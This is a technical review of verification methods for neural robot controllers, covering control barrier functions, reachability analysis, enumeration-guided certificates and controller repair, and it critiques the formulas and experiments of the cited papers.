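The boat cannot stop at once. Suppose it is moving at 1 metre per second, the barrier program requests 0.2, and the boat can slow by 0.5 metres per second each second. It needs 1.6 seconds to reach the requested speed and travels almost a metre in that time. The barrier condition assumes the boat is already moving at the requested speed, and the controller that sets the thrusts has no obstacle constraint. The simulated boat never collided, so the margin was large enough in those trials, but the invariance theorem does not account for the delay in slowing down.

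Combining the pieces this way causes further errors. Each neighbourhood has a rule about one action, so an input may be unsafe under one rule and safe under another. Suppose two neighbourhoods overlap, and ε-ProVe removes an input from the first because the policy wrongly turns left there. If the second neighbourhood's rule is about driving forward, the input stays in that neighbourhood, and the union puts it back into the safe set. To prevent this, the engineer has to remove all the unsafe boxes after forming the union.

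The union also contains only states near recorded collisions. Taken literally, it excludes a robot in the middle of an empty room, so a guarantee for robots that start inside the set would not cover that robot. Marzari and colleagues probably intended to remove the unsafe regions from the policy's whole state space, as they describe elsewhere.

Removing only the boxes labelled unsafe leaves ε-ProVe's undecided boxes in the safe set, so this use of the map is not conservative, although the paper describes it that way. A conservative method would keep only the boxes labelled safe, and even those may contain a small proportion of unsafe states.

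A state where the policy chooses a bad action may still be safe for the robot to enter. For example, the one-neuron controller makes a mistake when the obstacle is at 0.3 and the goal is at 0.9, but a filter could shorten the controller's step there. If the safe set excludes such states, the filter is stricter than it needs to be.

### From sensor readings to positions

The enumerated boxes are ranges of sensor readings, but the barrier function uses positions. The centroid of a box with 15 distance readings is a list of 15 distances, which does not determine a position because the same readings can occur in many places. Marzari and colleagues do not explain how they obtain the position $p_{\text{area}}$ from a box.

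Since the policy's input also includes the robot's position, they may have taken the centroid of the positions in each box. Their plots of the density of unsafe regions on a plan of each arena support this reading. Some regions lie in open space, where the policy tends to stop for no visible reason.

However, fixed positions would undermine one of the method's stated advantages. Marzari and colleagues say that the enumerated regions do not depend on the training environment and therefore carry over to new ones. This may be true of regions defined by sensor readings, since a wall 0.2 metres to the left produces much the same readings in any building. But a position where the robot often collided in one arena does not show where it would collide in an arena with different walls.

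An engineer could keep the regions in sensor space by comparing the live readings with the boxes at each step and enlarging the safe distance when the readings fall inside one. This would preserve independence from the environment, but the safe distance would jump whenever the readings entered or left a box, so the engineer would have to smooth it to obtain a differentiable $h$.

### The safe distance as printed

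The formula for $d_{\text{safe}}$ is backwards. It includes the distance between the robot and the unsafe area, so the required distance from the obstacle grows as the robot moves away from that area. Suppose the robot is on a line, with an obstacle at 2 metres, the centroid of an unsafe area at 1.2 metres, and $\sigma = 0.3$.

| Robot's position | Distance to obstacle | Distance to centroid | $d_{\text{safe}}$ | $h$ |
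|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 m | 2.5 m | 1.7 m | 2.89 | −2.10 |
| 0 m | 2.0 m | 1.2 m | 1.44 | 1.93 |
| 1.2 m | 0.8 m | 0 m | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The robot counts as safe at the centroid of the unsafe area and as unsafe 1.7 metres away from it. Within about 0.55 metres of the centroid, $\sigma$ is the larger of the two values, so the enumerated area has no effect where it should matter most. The formula also compares a distance with a squared distance, so the units do not match.

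The printed gradient of $h$ is $2(p - p_{\text{obs}})$, which treats $d_{\text{safe}}$ as a constant. When the unsafe area determines the safe distance, the correct gradient is

$$\nabla h = 2(p-p_{\text{obs}}) - 4\,\lVert p-p_{\text{area}}\rVert^2\,(p-p_{\text{area}}).$$

At position 0, the printed gradient is −4 and the correct one is about +2.9. With the printed gradient, the filter would compute that driving forward reduces $h$, when it actually increases $h$ as defined. The maximum in the formula also gives $h$ a kink where the two values are equal, but the study defines a control barrier function as smooth.

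These are probably errors in the write-up of the method. With $\alpha = 1$, the printed program would make a robot facing the obstacle at −0.5 metres reverse at 0.42 metres per second or more, and at −1 metre it would have to reverse at 2.4 metres per second or more. The robot would back away faster and faster from the obstacle and the unsafe area, and it could not have reached every target in the physical test.

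One small change would remove most of the trouble. If the formula used the distance between the obstacle and the centroid, without the square, it would read

$$d_{\text{safe}} = \max\bigl(\sigma,\; \lVert p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{area}}\rVert\bigr).$$

This distance does not depend on where the robot is, so the printed gradient would be correct for a static obstacle. In the example, the robot would have to stay 0.8 metres from the obstacle. That still allows the part of the unsafe area beyond the centroid, so an engineer would have to measure to the far edge to exclude the whole area. With several areas and obstacles, the method would also need a rule for matching them. We can only guess whether the program that ran on the robots used this formula.

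### The steering term

The constraint for the TurtleBot3 contains a term for turning that does not follow from the robot's stated motion. According to the model in the study, the robot moves in the direction it faces at speed $v$, and $\omega$ only changes that direction. Turning on the spot therefore does not change the distance to an obstacle. With a fixed safe distance, the rate of change of $h$ is

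$$\dot h = 2(p-p_{\text{obs}})^{\top}\begin{bmatrix}\cos\theta\\ \sin\theta\end{bmatrix} v ,$$

and $\omega$ does not appear. The second term in the printed constraint would be correct for a robot that slid sideways at speed $\omega$.

The corrected condition is $-0.8\,v + 0.16 \ge 0$, so the robot may drive at up to 0.2 metres per second. The printed program allowed 0.236 because it counted the slight right turn as movement away from the obstacle.

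The error can take the robot out of the safe set. If the obstacle is 0.24 metres ahead and 0.18 metres to the left, the robot is exactly at the 0.3-metre limit. The printed constraint then allows a forward speed of up to 0.3 metres per second if the robot turns right at 0.4 radians per second, but any forward movement at that moment brings the robot closer than the limit.

This may be another slip, since a similar term appears in a common method for controlling wheeled robots. In that method, the engineer controls a point a distance $\ell$ in front of the midpoint between the wheels, which moves sideways at speed $\ell\omega$ when the robot turns. The printed constraint is correct if $p$ is one metre ahead of the wheels, although that would be far for such a small robot. With a shorter $\ell$, the turning term needs the factor $\ell$, and the safe distance has to allow for the gap between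 the point and the robot's body.

Deleting the sideways term would make the condition correct but the filter less useful. The program could then only slow or reverse the robot, not steer it around an obstacle, so if the policy kept driving at a wall, the robot would stop in front of it. The sideways term might therefore have contributed to the high success rate.

### What the enumeration contributed

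The experiments compare the policy alone with the policy plus the complete barrier. None tests a barrier built without the enumerated regions, so they cannot show whether the enumeration contributed anything.

If $d_{\text{safe}}$ is always $\sigma$, the method reduces to an ordinary barrier around each obstacle that the sensors detect. For a robot that can stop instantly, this is a valid control barrier function, because stopping always satisfies the condition inside the safe set. It needs no collision records, no ε-ProVe and no knowledge of the policy. With accurate sensors and a correct constraint, it would prevent collisions with static obstacles by itself.

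The missing comparison would take little work. An engineer could fix $d_{\text{safe}}$ at $\sigma$ and repeat the simulated runs with the same policies and starting positions. Because the enumerated regions can only increase the safe distance, a second set of runs should use a larger fixed value, equal to the average distance under the full method. If the full method still had fewer collisions or reached more targets, the regions would contain information about where extra distance is useful.

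Recorded regions would be most likely to help where the live sensor readings are misleading, for example where averaging hides how close a narrow object is. If the policy often collided in such situations during training, a recorded region might indicate the obstacle. Randomly placed static obstacles would rarely create such situations, so the experiment should include thin posts and projecting corners.

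### Verifying a learned barrier function

In recent work on neural barrier functions, an engineer first trains a network to represent $h$, then uses a verifier to check the barrier condition over a whole region of states. This check includes the machine's motion, which the proposition about compact sets leaves out.

A small example shows what such a proof involves. Suppose a robot at distance $x$ from a wall approaches at speed $s$ and can brake by 1 metre per second every second. Consider a barrier function with a single neuron:

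$$h(x, s) = x - s - \mathrm{ReLU}(s - 1).$$

While the robot brakes, $x$ changes at the rate $-s$ and $s$ changes at the rate $-1$. At speeds up to 1 metre per second, the neuron is off and $h$ changes at the rate $1 - s$, which is never negative. At higher speeds, the neuron is on and the rate is $2 - s$. Braking therefore keeps $h$ from falling at any speed up to 2 metres per second, so a robot that starts with $h \ge 0$ can stay in the set. Without the neuron, the proof would fail at 1.5 metres per second, where $x - s$ falls at the rate 0.5.

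This barrier function rules out states in which the robot obeys a one-step rule but is driving too fast to stop. For example, $h$ is −0.7 when the robot is 0.3 metres from the wall and driving at 1 metre per second. The function is somewhat cautious, since it requires a distance of 1 metre at that speed when the robot could stop in half a metre. Adding neurons could reduce the difference.

Ren and colleagues turn this kind of calculation into an exact test for ReLU networks, which are linear within each region where the same neurons are on. The set where $h \ge 0$ is forward invariant exactly when $h$ does not fall at the boundary in any linear region that the boundary properly crosses or runs along. Their program uses interval bounds to find one such region, then moves from neighbour to neighbour until it has followed the whole boundary. A constraint solver checks each region.

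Because the test is exact, a failure proves that the barrier function is wrong. According to Ren and colleagues, earlier methods could not prove this because they used stricter conditions that a correct function might also fail. The test applies to a system whose controller is already fixed, such as the braking robot. In the worst case, the number of regions grows as fast as in exact preimage methods.

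*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) verifies the barrier condition for a machine that can choose from a limited range of actions. Ordinary bound propagation bounds $h$, but the barrier condition also contains the gradient of $h$ multiplied by the machine's motion. The method therefore bounds the gradient layer by layer and replaces products of two changing quantities with linear bounds. For example, if $a$ and $b$ are both between 0 and 1, then $ab$ is at least 0 and at least $a + b - 1$.

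The program divides the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions, and tries to prove the condition in each. Where the bounds are inconclusive, it splits the simplex at its longest edge and tries again. It can also prove that a candidate barrier function is wrong.

On two benchmarks whose networks had two layers of 64 neurons, this took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, compared with 635 and 1,820 seconds for the constraint solver dReal. On two others, the new method took 25 and 145 seconds, while dReal ran out of time. The slowest proof, probably for a cart balancing a pole (four state variables), took 36 minutes and required checking about three million regions. The method certified all six benchmarks completely on a desktop computer. An engineer using such a proof still has to check that the certified set does not reach the edge of the searched region, because the system could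 leave the set there.

Accounting for limits on the actions makes verification harder. *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (2025) reports that the limits required additional variables and slowed the proofs. But without the limits, a barrier function could rely on braking harder than the machine can.

Most robots choose a new action at fixed intervals, so a condition for continuous time may not cover what happens between two decisions. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses a condition for whole steps instead:

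$$h(x_{\text{next}}) - h(x) \ge -\bar\alpha\,h(x), \qquad 0 \le \bar\alpha \le 1 .$$

If $h$ is now 0.5 and $\bar\alpha$ is 0.2, $h$ must be at least 0.4 after the next step. Li, Zhong and colleagues explain that many control properties, including barrier conditions, reduce to showing that an expression keeps the same sign throughout a region, which is the kind of property α,β-CROWN can check. The engineer can put the machine's motion, the controller and the barrier function into one calculation and verify them together.

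For the TurtleBot3, an engineer could describe the state with four variables: the distance and direction to a single obstacle and the robot's two speeds. The cart and pole also has four variables, so a proof may be feasible. Each additional obstacle would add a constraint, and the engineer would have to check separately that there is always an action that satisfies all of them. The proof also assumes that the robot knows its speed and the obstacle's position accurately, which averaged distance readings do not ensure.

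Enumeration can still help build such a barrier function if it searches for states where the candidate violates the barrier condition, as in enumeration-guided training of safety certificates.

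## Certifying safety over many steps

A filter that blocks only one-step violations can act too late. Suppose a car is $d$ metres from a line it must not cross and drives at $v$ metres per step, with both whole numbers and $v$ at most 5. At each step, the controller lowers the speed by 1, keeps it or raises it by 1, and the car then moves by its new speed. A policy that always keeps a speed of 4 takes the car from 10 metres to 6 and then to 2. Neither step crosses the line, so a one-step rule allows both. From 2 metres, the car crosses the line even if it brakes, because it still moves 3 metres in the next step. The filter had to start braking at 6 metres, so that the car would move 3, 2 and then 1 metres and stop on the line.

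Braking from speed $v$ takes $v(v-1)/2$ metres. A state with less room than that is unrecoverable whatever the controller does, so the filter has to keep the car out of it.

### Working backwards from the failure

The delivery drone's shield built its list of unrecoverable cells by working backwards from the failures, and the same calculation works for the car. The table shows the distance below which a state is on the list after each round.

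| Speed | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 |

The first round gives the states in which every action breaks the one-step rule. At speed 5, these states cover less than half of the unrecoverable distances.

Control engineers call the finished list a backward reachable tube. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) defines it as the states from which the system will enter the failure set within a given time, whatever the controller does, under a worst-case disturbance such as wind.

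A particular policy usually fails from more states than the best possible one. At speed 4, the car will cross the line in the next step from any distance below 3 metres if it brakes, below 4 if it keeps its speed, and below 5 if it accelerates. To find where a trained policy fails, an engineer needs the set of unsafe states for the actions that policy takes, so the calculation has to go backwards through its neural network.

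Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, explain why this is difficult. A ReLU that outputs zero could have had any input from zero downwards, and a layer's weights often cannot be inverted. Their method therefore only ever runs the network analysis forwards:

1. Ignore the network and find a box containing every state from which some permitted action leads to the failure set in one step.
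2. Bound the network's output over that box.
3. Shrink the box to the states from which an action within those bounds leads to the failure set.
4. Take the result as the new target and repeat.

The returned box contains every state from which the policy fails, and possibly others, which is the kind of error a filter can tolerate.

### Working forwards, and how the error grows

Forward analysis starts from a set of initial states and computes a set that contains every possible next state. Li, Zhong and colleagues do this by treating the policy and the machine's motion as one function and bounding it with α,β-CROWN. Repeating the computation gives one set for each time step, and the system is safe over those steps if none of the sets overlaps the failure set.

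The sets are usually simple shapes, which can cause false alarms. Rober and colleagues describe a robot that passes an obstacle on one side or the other, depending on where it starts. A single convex set that contains both routes also contains the obstacle, so forward analysis cannot certify the robot. Backward analysis starts from the obstacle and certifies the robot by showing that no initial state leads to a collision.

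Both directions accumulate error. Suppose the set of possible states starts as a square and each step turns it by 45 degrees, roughly as happens to the position and speed of a weight bouncing on a spring. If the analysis encloses the result in an upright box at every step, each box is $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide as the last. After eight steps the true set is back where it began, but the box is 16 times as wide as the original square and has 256 times its area. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* calls this the wrapping effect and reports that it caused rapidly growing errors when researchers alternated between analysing the network and analysing the system.

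To remedy this, Rober and colleagues put the equations for several steps into one optimisation problem and draw a box only at the end. In the example, this would return the original square. Each added step makes the problem harder to solve, so for nonlinear systems they draw a box after every few steps.

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the error can be. Going back five steps from the failure set of a simulated aircraft with six state variables, an earlier method returned a box with a volume of 373,000, and the paper's method returned one with a volume of 125. Both boxes contain the true set, so more than 99.9 per cent of the larger one was error, partly because the earlier method kept running out of time.

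They also combine the two directions, analysing forwards from the initial states for most of the period and backwards from the failure set for the rest. The system is safe if the two resulting sets do not overlap and no earlier forward set touches the failure set. For a simulated car over 50 steps, 47 forwards and three backwards, the combined analysis cut the time to prove collision avoidance from 2,928 to 409 seconds with the largest controller. On an easy task, it was slower than forward analysis alone, taking about 6 seconds instead of 2.

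A proof over 50 steps says nothing about the fifty-first. A filter that runs indefinitely needs a set that the system never leaves.

### The Hamilton-Jacobi value function

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability describes such a set by a single function. Let $h(x)$ be positive when state $x$ breaks the safety constraint and zero or negative otherwise. For a fixed policy $\pi$, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, define the value function as the worst constraint value on the whole trajectory:

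$$V^{\pi}(x) = \max_{t \ge 0} h(x_t), \qquad x_0 = x .$$

For the car, $h$ can be $-d$. If the policy always brakes, the value is $v(v-1)/2 - d$, the distance by which the car will overshoot the line. At speed 4, the value is 2 when the car is 4 metres away and −4 when it is 10 metres away. The states with $V^{\pi} \le 0$ are exactly those from which braking keeps the car safe forever. This sign convention is the opposite of that for a control barrier function, which is positive on the safe side. Some authors use the barrier function's convention for the value too. For example, *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) makes the value non-negative where the system is safe.

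The value of a state follows from the value of the next one:

$$V^{\pi}(x) = \max\{h(x),\; V^{\pi}(f(x))\},$$

where $f(x)$ is the next state under the policy. The classical theory instead uses the best possible controller, continuous time and the worst disturbance, which turns the recursion into a partial differential equation. Engineers solve this on a grid of states, and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) and *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) both give the same limit: the cost grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 values per variable, the car needs 10,000 grid points and a robot arm with six variables needs a trillion.

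A neural network can approximate the value function without a grid. Training on the recursion directly often fails to converge, so researchers usually train on a discounted version:

$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\,h(x) + \gamma \max\{h(x),\, V(f(x))\}, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1 .$$

Discounting makes distant failures count for less, so the resulting safe set is too large. If the car is 5 metres from the line at speed 4, it will overshoot by 1 metre, so the state's true value is 1. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the discounted value is −0.81, so the state counts as safe. Moving $\gamma$ closer to 1 reduces this error, but the network also introduces approximation errors.

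### Two conditions that a verifier can check

Proving that a network equals the true value function everywhere is practically impossible. Yang and colleagues ask only that the set where $V \le 0$ be safe to use, which needs two properties at every state in it:

$$V(x) \le 0 \;\Rightarrow\; h(x) \le 0, \qquad\qquad V(x) \le 0 \;\Rightarrow\; V(f(x)) \le 0 .$$

A controller that starts in a given set of states stays safe for all time if the set meets two conditions. First, every state in the set satisfies the safety constraint. Second, the set is forward invariant under the policy, meaning that from any state in the set, the next state is also in the set. Each condition involves at most one step, so a verifier can check both without following a trajectory.

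The following table applies them to four rules for calling a state of the braking car safe.

| Safe if | Result |
|---|---|
| $d \ge v$ | Fails: from 4 metres at speed 4, braking leads to 1 metre at speed 3, outside the set |
| $d \ge 2v$ | Fails: from 10 metres at speed 5, braking leads to 6 metres at speed 4, outside the set |
| $d \ge 4v$ | Passes, but demands 20 metres at speed 5 |
| $d \ge v(v-1)/2$ | Passes, and demands 10 metres at speed 5 |

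The rule $d \ge v$ is dangerous because it accepts a state from which the car will cross the line two steps later. The rule $d \ge 2v$ accepts no such state but still fails the two conditions. Yang and colleagues call these conditions necessary and sufficient for a set of states that stay safe, but this example shows that they are only sufficient. Samari and colleagues similarly note that failing to find a barrier certificate for a nonlinear system does not show that the system is unsafe.

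Repairing the rule $d \ge 2v$ also shows why training tends to shrink the certified set. The engineer can remove the state at 10 metres or add the one at 6 metres. Adding is better because both states are recoverable, but training on the violation can just as easily remove the 10-metre state by raising the network's value there. In some of Yang and colleagues' experiments, the set disappeared altogether. Their remedy rewards the network for including any state that obeys the constraint and enters the set in one step. For the car, this would add the states at 0 metres with speed 1, 1 metre with speed 2, 3 metres with speed 3, and 6 metres with speed 4, in that order.

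### Training on enumerated violations

Yang and colleagues search for violations with gradient attacks and run a mixed-integer verifier when the attacks stop finding any. If the attacks missed any, the verifier finds one, training resumes, and the cycle may repeat many times.

In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues replace the attack with a search for whole regions of violations:

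$$\{\,x : V(x) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ \max\{h(x),\, V(f(x))\} > 0\,\}.$$

Before the search starts, the method fixes a backup controller and trains networks to approximate the constraint function and the system's motion under that controller. It then pre-trains $V$ using these networks and shrinks its safe set to make the first candidate cautious. Each later round trains $V$ on confirmed violations found in the enumerated boxes or near earlier violations. Once several rounds have found no violations, the verifier checks $V$.

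Clement and colleagues tested this on five simulated systems, using value networks with two layers of 32 neurons. They measured the share of feasible states that the final certificate contained, counting a state as feasible if the backup controller, starting from that state, kept the system safe for 100 steps. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Task | State variables | Certified, attack | Certified, enumeration | Time, attack | Time, enumeration |
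|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
| Model racing car | 4 | none | 61.6% | timed out | 1,729 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

The robot arm has three joints and must not hit a wall in front of it. The gain on this task, from 49.0 to 69.9 per cent, is much larger than the variation between runs. The saving in time is less certain. The three attack runs took 7,955 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 10,340 seconds, which is possible only if one run took more than 19,000 seconds. The other two must then have averaged at most about 2,100 seconds, not much more than with enumeration. The times for the cart and pole varied much less, so the fourfold speed-up there is better supported.

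The certified share for the cart and pole did not improve. Clement and colleagues say this is because axis-aligned boxes fit the curved boundary of the violating region badly, which made many sampled states useless for training. They suggest using rotated boxes or polyhedra instead.

Fewer failed proofs explain only part of the savings. On the pendulum, both methods called the verifier once, for a few seconds, and enumeration still halved the total time, so the difference there must come from the search and the training.

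Clement and colleagues also tried drawing states uniformly from the whole state space and keeping the violations. On the pendulum, this took 1,934 rounds of training on average, compared with 1,563 for enumeration. On the arm, it produced no certificate within 5,000 rounds, while enumeration needed 2,129. Uniform sampling probably fails on the arm because violations become rare as training proceeds. If one state in a million is a violation, a batch of several thousand will almost always contain none.

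The enumerator also starts from uniformly drawn points, so its advantage must come from drawing many more states from the same box after a hit. The uniform version seems to have also lacked the search near known violations. If so, the test does not separate the benefit of the boxes from the benefit of that search.

The advantage over attacks persisted on the pendulum with a larger value network of two 64-neuron layers. Enumeration needed 496 rounds instead of 965 when the mixed-integer verifier did the proof, and 609 instead of 906 with α,β-CROWN. This test was not repeated on the harder tasks.

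### The filter and its proof

At each step, the filter predicts where the policy's action $u$ would take the system. It executes the action if the predicted state has $V \le 0$ and otherwise uses the backup controller:

$$\tilde u = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } V(f(x,u)) \le 0,\\ \pi_b(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Under the certified rule $d \ge 4v$, suppose the car is at 20 metres and speed 4. If it keeps its speed, it reaches 16 metres at speed 4, which is just inside the certified set, so the filter allows it. If it accelerates, it reaches 15 metres at speed 5, where the rule requires 20, so the filter brakes. A filter using the exact set would allow the acceleration, since 10 metres are enough at speed 5. A certificate that contains only 70 per cent of the feasible states causes unnecessary interventions like this.

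If the system starts in the certified set, it stays there and therefore stays safe. The check approves only actions that keep the system in the set, and the backup also keeps it there because the set is forward invariant under it. The proof doesn't depend on the policy, so the policy can be any network of any size.

The argument depends on the system starting inside the set and on the network exactly imitating the system's motion under the backup there. If the car's brakes responded one step late, it would go from 6 metres at speed 4 to 2 metres at speed 4 and then cross the line, although the exact rule had certified the starting state. Clement and colleagues propose adding a margin to absorb such errors. If the prediction is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ and $V$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the verifier can check $V(f(x)) \le -L\varepsilon$ instead of $V(f(x)) \le 0$. This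 requires a reliable $\varepsilon$, but Samari and colleagues report that the mismatch between a learned model and the true system is hard to quantify.

The constraint function is also learned. A small ReLU network can represent a straight-line constraint exactly, but the arm's constraint is a sum of cosines, so the first condition has a modelling error too. The model's predicted states must also stay inside the box that the verifier searched. Clement and colleagues assume this, while Li, Zhong and colleagues include it in a similar stability condition that the verifier checks.

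### What the racing car's collisions show

The racing car is a tenth of full size. Its certificate uses the car's sideways distance from the planned path, its heading error, and the free space on the left and right. A planner draws a path around obstacles, a standard path-following controller steers, and the backup steers towards the middle of the free corridor. Clement and colleagues ran each version five times with randomly placed obstacles in a physics simulator, with a steering delay of 0.11 seconds and disturbed sensor readings.

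| Controller | Runs with a collision | Steps on which the filter intervened |
|---|---|---|
| Path follower alone | 5 of 5 | – |
| Backup alone | 4 of 5 | – |
| Path follower with filter | 0 of 5 | 58% |

Five runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 45 per cent. Even so, the filter almost certainly helped. If it made no difference, the chance of all five collisions occurring in the runs with the path follower alone would be only 1 in 252.

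Running alone, the backup collided in four runs. If the certified set were forward invariant in the simulator, the backup would never have collided from a start inside it. So in those four runs, either the car started outside the set or the simulator did not behave like the verified model.

Several features of the model are reasons to suspect the second. The model keeps the width of the corridor constant, but in a real run the corridor narrows when an obstacle comes into view. With the permitted steering, the car needs about 2 metres of track to move 0.3 metres sideways and straighten out. If the car first detects an obstacle that requires this move from 1 metre away, the state jumps from safe to unrecoverable by steering, even though the car has obeyed the filter throughout. The model also leaves out the steering delay. The filter compensated for the delay by predicting the state at which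 a new command would take effect, but the proof does not cover this correction.

The theorem alone therefore cannot explain the absence of collisions. A planner steered the filtered car around obstacles early, and the car braked whenever its predicted state fell outside the certified set. Braking is not part of the verified system, which has no speed variable. A run with the planner and the emergency brake but without the certificate would show what the certificate added.

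Clement and colleagues then used the same certificate on the physical car, which passed six obstacles on a new track without a collision. The test shows that the filter can run on the real car, but it involved too little driving to estimate a failure rate.

### Repairing the controller instead

ReachECO, a method by Kresse and colleagues, patches individual cells of a controller to remove the policy's mistakes before deployment instead of overriding them at runtime. It uses forward reachability to decide which cells to patch.

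For the car that always keeps a speed of 4, forward analysis follows it from 10 metres to 6 and then 2, and finds that the next step crosses the line. ReachECO first looks for a better action at 2 metres, but even braking fails there, so it goes back to 6 metres and looks for an action that leaves a safe choice for the next two steps. Braking does, so the new controller brakes at 6 metres. The analysis then resumes from the earliest step that the change affects. When several failures require different actions in the same cell, a constraint solver looks for one assignment that satisfies them all. If the search reaches the initial states without finding a solution, ReachECO reports that it could not certify a repair.

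Giving the program the unrecoverable states makes the search much shorter, because it can reject a bad action after one step instead of following its consequences. On a cruise-control task with distances up to 30 metres, verification and repair took 163 seconds on average when the program started with only the collision states, 29 seconds when it recorded unrecoverable states as it found them, and 3 seconds when it had the exact set from the start.

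ReachECO certified all five cruise-control policies for unlimited time, and their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. Kresse and colleagues also retrained policies for another 200,000 steps with a reward for obeying the safety rule, but all of those policies had collisions in tests.

In another task, a car controller completed 1,000 simulated runs without a violation, but the analysis found a possible collision after three steps. Clean test runs are therefore weak evidence that a controller can be certified. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, after which the proof succeeded. The test runs almost never reached some of those cells. They may contain rare failures, or the failures may exist only in the over-approximated sets. In a docking task, one of three controllers failed in about a quarter of the runs from the region to be certified. Repairing and verifying it took 1.1 hours and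 changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

### Repair and filtering compared

A repaired controller still performs its task with its own actions outside the changed cells, whereas the racing car's filter took over on more than half of all steps. The analysis also covers the motion between decisions, which Clement and colleagues' step-by-step conditions leave out.

The filter works with any policy, whereas the engineer has to repeat a repair whenever the controller or the set of initial states changes. Both methods depend on a model of the system, and neither has been shown to work with many state variables. Kresse and colleagues call scaling to more variables their most important open problem.

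An engineer could also use a repaired controller to build a filter. When the forward analysis of the repaired controller stops producing new states, the last set it computed is forward invariant under that controller. The controller could then serve as the backup for a faster or more capable policy, which could act as long as its next state stayed in the set and the motion in between avoided the failure states. The unrecoverable states that ReachECO records during the repair are not enough to build a filter, because the list may be incomplete.

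## Coverage, confidence and cost compared

Certificates and repaired controllers depend on a model of the machine's motion, but the methods that map a policy's one-step errors need only the network and a written rule. Researchers can therefore run these methods on the same networks and compare the results. Marzari and colleagues published such a comparison in the 2025 paper that introduced RF-ProVe.

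### Four methods on the same networks

The comparison covers four methods: an exact preimage method, PREMAP, ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe. The exact method and PREMAP prove that every point in their regions has the right label, while ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe test boxes at random points. Marzari and colleagues set a coverage target of 90 per cent for VCAS (a group of aircraft collision-avoidance networks) and Dubinsrejoin (the formation-flying task), and 75 per cent for Cartpole (a cart balancing a pole) and Lunarlander. The sampling methods had to keep the wrongly labelled share below 0.5 per cent, with 99.9 per cent confidence.

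| Task | Method | Regions | Coverage | Wrong label | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Cartpole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32.4 s |
| Cartpole | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.5% | 0.27% | 2 s |
| Cartpole | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
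| Lunarlander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85.4 s |
| Lunarlander | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12.2 s |
| Lunarlander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

The exact method appears only for VCAS because it cannot handle the larger networks in the other tasks. On VCAS, it took about 500 times as long as PREMAP and more than 20,000 times as long as RF-ProVe.

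Marzari and colleagues set a coverage target for the approximate methods, so these methods' coverage on the first three tasks mostly reflects that target. The running times and numbers of regions are more informative. RF-ProVe returned the fewest regions on every task, tying with PREMAP on VCAS, but ε-ProVe took less than half as long on Cartpole and about a fifth as long on Lunarlander. Coverage differed widely between methods only on Dubinsrejoin, where RF-ProVe was best on every measure except the proof.

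PREMAP's shortfall on Dubinsrejoin may be partly due to a limit on the number of splits. Its developers' paper, *PREMAP* (2024), used a limit of 1,000. Each split adds one polytope, and the run in the table ended with 1,002, so it probably reached a similar limit. A higher limit would have raised coverage slowly. In the developers' tests, PREMAP covered 75 per cent of the same region with 677 polytopes, so the additional 325 in the table's run added less than four percentage points. At that rate, PREMAP would have needed about 1,000 more to reach 90 per cent.

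Marzari and colleagues also built two of the four methods themselves, and they left out PREMAP2, a faster version of PREMAP that they cite. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* that PREMAP2 covered 96.4 per cent of the VCAS region in 0.8 seconds. They used a different computer, so the times are not directly comparable, but on this task a sound method seems to be nearly as fast as sampling.

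PREMAP2 did much worse on Dubinsrejoin, covering 46.5 per cent in ten minutes on a narrower range of inputs. Björklund and colleagues had it split the problem by neurons, treating the "on" and "off" cases of one neuron separately. The original PREMAP can split the input ranges instead. In its developers' tests, this method reached 75 per cent coverage on the same narrow range in about three minutes.

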